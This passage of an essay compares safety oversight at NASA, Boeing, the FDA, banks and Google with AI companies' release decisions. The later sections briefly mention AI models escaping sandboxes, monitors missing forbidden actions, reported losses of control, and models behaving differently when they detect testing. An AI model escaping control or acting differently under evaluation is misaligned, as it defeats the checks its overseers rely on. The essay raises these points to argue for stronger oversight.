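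The safe flight doesn't prove that Griffin was right, any more than the earlier safe flights proved that the O-rings were sound. But he knew about the objection, took responsibility for rejecting it and gave a reason that other people could check. None of the senior officials responsible for launching *Challenger* had the chance to do the same. NASA's reforms had made objections much harder to ignore, though objectors still had no veto.

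### Boeing and the safety staff it paid

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers check designs on its behalf, but the manufacturer pays them and manages their careers. Boeing employees did much of this work on the 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

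The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the fullest account of how this worked. Democratic staff wrote it after collecting about 600,000 pages of records and holding two dozen official interviews. It includes an internal Boeing survey from November 2016, about four months before the FAA certified the aircraft. Of the authorised employees who responded, 39% perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

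The survey doesn't show that any of these employees approved something they knew to be dangerous, and respondents may have differed in what they considered undue pressure. But Boeing ran the survey itself, before the disaster, so hindsight didn't shape the answers. The 29% who were afraid to report undue pressure are more worrying than the 39% who felt it, because a company can't easily correct pressure it doesn't hear about.

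The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) also found several cases in which authorised employees failed to alert the FAA to possible problems. Some FAA officials said FAA managers had overruled the agency's experts at Boeing's request. An outside regulator can therefore come under the same pressure as a company's staff, especially if its officials see helping the industry as part of their job.

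Claims Journal (2020) reports that the FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation in June 2019 and March 2020 about possible undue pressure on Boeing employees who work on the FAA's behalf. In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which the Senate Commerce Committee described as a response to the 737 MAX crashes. The act made it illegal for a Boeing supervisor to interfere with these employees.

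In February 2024, five years after the second crash, an expert panel that the FAA convened under the act found that Boeing had reorganised the management of these employees, which reduced the opportunities for retaliation but didn't eliminate them. Managers could still punish someone through salary decisions or by ranking her high on the list of people to furlough. Boeing still hadn't fully separated safety decisions from decisions about pay, even with a law against interference.

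AI companies have done less to separate safety evaluators from commercial pressure. An evaluator at OpenAI or Anthropic doesn't act for a regulator, no law specifically forbids product managers from pressuring her, and her shares may be worth more than her salary. Boeing's staff had special protections and still worried about reporting such pressure, so AI evaluators probably do too.

### Drug approvals just before a deadline

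Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had deadlines for reviewing new drugs. It risks losing some of the fees that pay its staff if it doesn't decide nine out of ten applications on time. Once it has missed a deadline, it has much less reason to hurry. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that the FDA was about eight times as likely to approve an urgent drug in the sixth month, when the deadline fell, as in the fourth. Before the deadlines existed, approvals didn't bunch in this way.

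An earlier study, *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008), found that drugs approved just before a deadline turned out to be less safe. The FDA objected that its database gave different approval times. Janet Woodcock, the agency's head of drug evaluation, said, "FDA won't approve a drug if we're not ready" (quoted in KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*).

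Carpenter admitted that the FDA had found mistakes, but said its records contained errors too. He corrected the figures and added newer data. According to Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds*, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline later received the FDA's most serious safety warning or left the market, compared with 5% of the 226 others. These percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so the difference of ten percentage points is uncertain, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 2 to 18 points.

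The 2012 study covered 337 drugs and controlled for the disease, the drug's novelty and the manufacturer's experience. The odds of a serious new warning were 3.3 times as high for drugs approved within two months before the deadline, and the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.9 times as high. Still, the delay itself could be a sign of trouble, because a drug with confusing trial results may take longer to review and also be more dangerous. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) cites two other studies that challenge the robustness of the 2008 results.

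Cohen and his co-authors found a similar pattern without formal deadlines. In a sample that included the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, regulators made nearly 19% of their approvals in December, compared with the roughly 8% expected if approvals were spread evenly across the year. Drugs approved in these year-end rushes led to more reports of hospitalisation and death. They didn't look more novel or complicated than other drugs, so difficult cases are less likely to explain the whole pattern.

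They estimate very roughly that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. But they can't measure how many patients benefited from getting a drug sooner, so they don't claim that rushing does more harm than good. If regulators are usually too cautious, a hurried approval could be an improvement, though the time of year isn't a good reason to be less cautious.

A launch date at an AI company could have the same effect, because people notice a missed date sooner than a poor review. Cohen and his co-authors suggest a "holding tank", in which regulators would review some drugs from busy periods again before final approval. An AI company could similarly release a model that passed its tests in launch week only to a limited group of users until a second team had checked the results.

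### Does a senior risk manager make a bank safer?

Banks also employ people whose job is to object to profitable risks. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored more than 70 large US bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management from 1995 to 2010. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive, was among its best-paid people and had higher pay relative to the chief executive's. The experience and activity of the board's risk committee also counted.

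Banks with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and their profits and share prices held up better. They also had lower "tail risk", which Ellul and Yerramilli measured by how far a bank's shares fell on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk and higher profits the following year.

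A cautious bank might pay its risk officer well and also avoid dangerous loans for other reasons. In that case, promoting the risk officer at a reckless bank would achieve little. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this problem by following the same banks over time, which removes the effect of fixed differences between banks. But a new chief executive might promote the risk officer and cut risky lending in the same year, and the promotion would then appear to have caused the cuts. If a bank instead hires a strong risk officer because it plans to take more risks, the study would understate how much she helps.

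The study is decent evidence that rank matters, and it is the only one here that measures rank directly across many companies. Researchers couldn't repeat it at most AI companies, because few of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues reviewed describe a dedicated risk executive. Banks, unlike AI companies, can also compare a risk officer's warnings with decades of data on which loans failed.

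### Google's error budgets

In *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), Google engineers describe how the company uses an "error budget" to settle one kind of release dispute. Its software developers want to release new features quickly, while its site reliability engineers, who keep services running, know that new releases cause many of the failures. Product managers set a target for how much of the time a service must work, and the remaining time is the budget for failures. Developers can keep releasing until failures use up that budget.

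A service with a 99.9% uptime target can fail for 0.1% of the 43,200 minutes in a 30-day month, or about 43 minutes.

| Availability target | Failures allowed in 30 days | 20-minute failures before releases stop |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 432 minutes | 22 |
| 99.9% | 43.2 minutes | 3 |
| 99.99% | 4.3 minutes | 1 |

The engineers don't have to persuade anyone that the next release is dangerous. If developers have used 40 of their 43 minutes, they have their own reason to test the release carefully. The two sides still bargain over the target, but in advance, as with a capability threshold. In an example policy Google has published, a team that overspends its budget halts all releases except urgent repairs and security fixes. The chief technology officer settles any dispute about the calculation, so an executive can still make the final decision.

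Error budgets work because failures are frequent, easy to measure and temporary, but a catastrophe caused by an AI model would be none of these. Nobody would accept a budget of one catastrophe a year, and stopping releases after one had happened would be too late.

A record without catastrophes is also very weak evidence of safety. If a company has released 12 models without a disaster, the true risk could be as high as 22% per release, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show from its record alone that the risk was below one in 1,000, the company would need about 3,000 releases without a disaster, which would take about 875 years at one release every three and a half months.

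A company could instead set a budget for smaller failures that might lead to a disaster, such as a model escaping from its sandbox or a monitor missing a forbidden action. For example, it might allow two escapes a quarter and pause all large training runs after the third. OpenAI reported 80-odd losses of control to California, which suggests that such events are common enough to be counted.

A budget for AI failures could lead people to argue about what counts as an escape. NASA's booster project tolerated O-ring damage by not calling it an anomaly, and a research manager who is one escape away from a pause would be tempted to do the same. The budget would therefore need a rule like the *Columbia* board's, which took the job of classifying anomalies away from the project.

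### Ethics staff who had to persuade

Technology companies had safety staff with little authority long before the current disputes. *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), by Bogdana Rakova, Jingying Yang and two colleagues, is based on interviews with 26 people who worked on the fairness and social effects of AI systems in industry. Many said their companies acted mainly after bad publicity or other outside pressure. Employers often judged staff by measures that didn't include this work, so people did it on top of their official jobs.

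Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and two colleagues interviewed 25 technology workers for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) and identified three obstacles to ethics work. Product launches took priority, the benefits of ethics work were hard to quantify, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics staff depended on. Without authority, these staff had to win over product teams one at a time. When a friendly product manager moved to another team, the ethics staff had to start again. They also took a personal risk whenever they raised a problem, particularly if they came from marginalised groups.

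These obstacles help explain why reorganising a safety team can weaken it even when nobody loses their job. Ethics staff did better when they could attach their checks to a process that product teams already followed, because they no longer had to ask for a favour each time. A safety evaluator could likewise add dangerous-capability tests to the automatic checks that every version of a model has to pass.

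But persuasion has limits. In another 2023 study, *It's About Power*, David Gray Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 people. Some had fixed problems or refused to do certain work, but many felt they had no power to change the decisions that worried them most. Some kept quiet because they feared losing their income or visa.

All three studies rely on what staff say about their own companies, and frustrated staff may be more willing to be interviewed. Much of the work the studies describe concerned fairness or privacy, which rarely threatens a whole launch. Safety teams at leading AI companies have published thresholds, more money, and chief executives who talk about extinction. They should find it easier to get leadership to listen, but they also ask for more expensive concessions.

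### What carries over to AI releases

The best-documented cases come from disasters, which makes them a biased sample. Investigators studied the night before *Challenger* flew in detail because the shuttle was lost. Nobody has counted how often engineers at NASA or Boeing asked for a delay, lost the argument and turned out to be wrong. The accidents can show how warnings fail to get through, but not how often a company should act on them. The drug and bank studies are more useful for that kind of question because they include cases where nothing went wrong.

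*Challenger*'s lesson about the burden of proof applies well to AI companies, because it doesn't depend on the technology. OpenAI's safety cases for training runs put the burden on the people who want to proceed. NASA's normal reviews did the same, but in 1986 NASA reversed that rule in one evening without anyone announcing it. Lund said he only realised this several days later. An AI company could guard against the same mistake by having someone outside the launch team ask, at every go/no-go meeting, which side has to prove its case.

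Other industries' technical standards are hard to apply to AI. Thiokol's engineers knew which part might fail and at what temperatures they would worry. An AI evaluator may not know what form a failure would take, and the model may behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Drug regulators can use trials that compare patients who took a drug with those who didn't, but AI companies have no test as good for catastrophic risks. An AI safety team with an aviation engineer's authority would still lack the engineer's knowledge.

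AI companies also face different competitive pressures from NASA and Boeing. NASA had no rival about to launch its own shuttle. Boeing competed with Airbus, but it still needed FAA certification before it could deliver an aircraft. No American regulator has to certify an AI model before its release, so an AI company depends more on its internal veto to stop an unsafe one.

AI companies can release a model to 1% of users and watch for problems before expanding access, whereas NASA had no way to launch a shuttle partway to check the O-rings. Staged release doesn't help with a model that could escape during training, because that risk arises before the model has any users.
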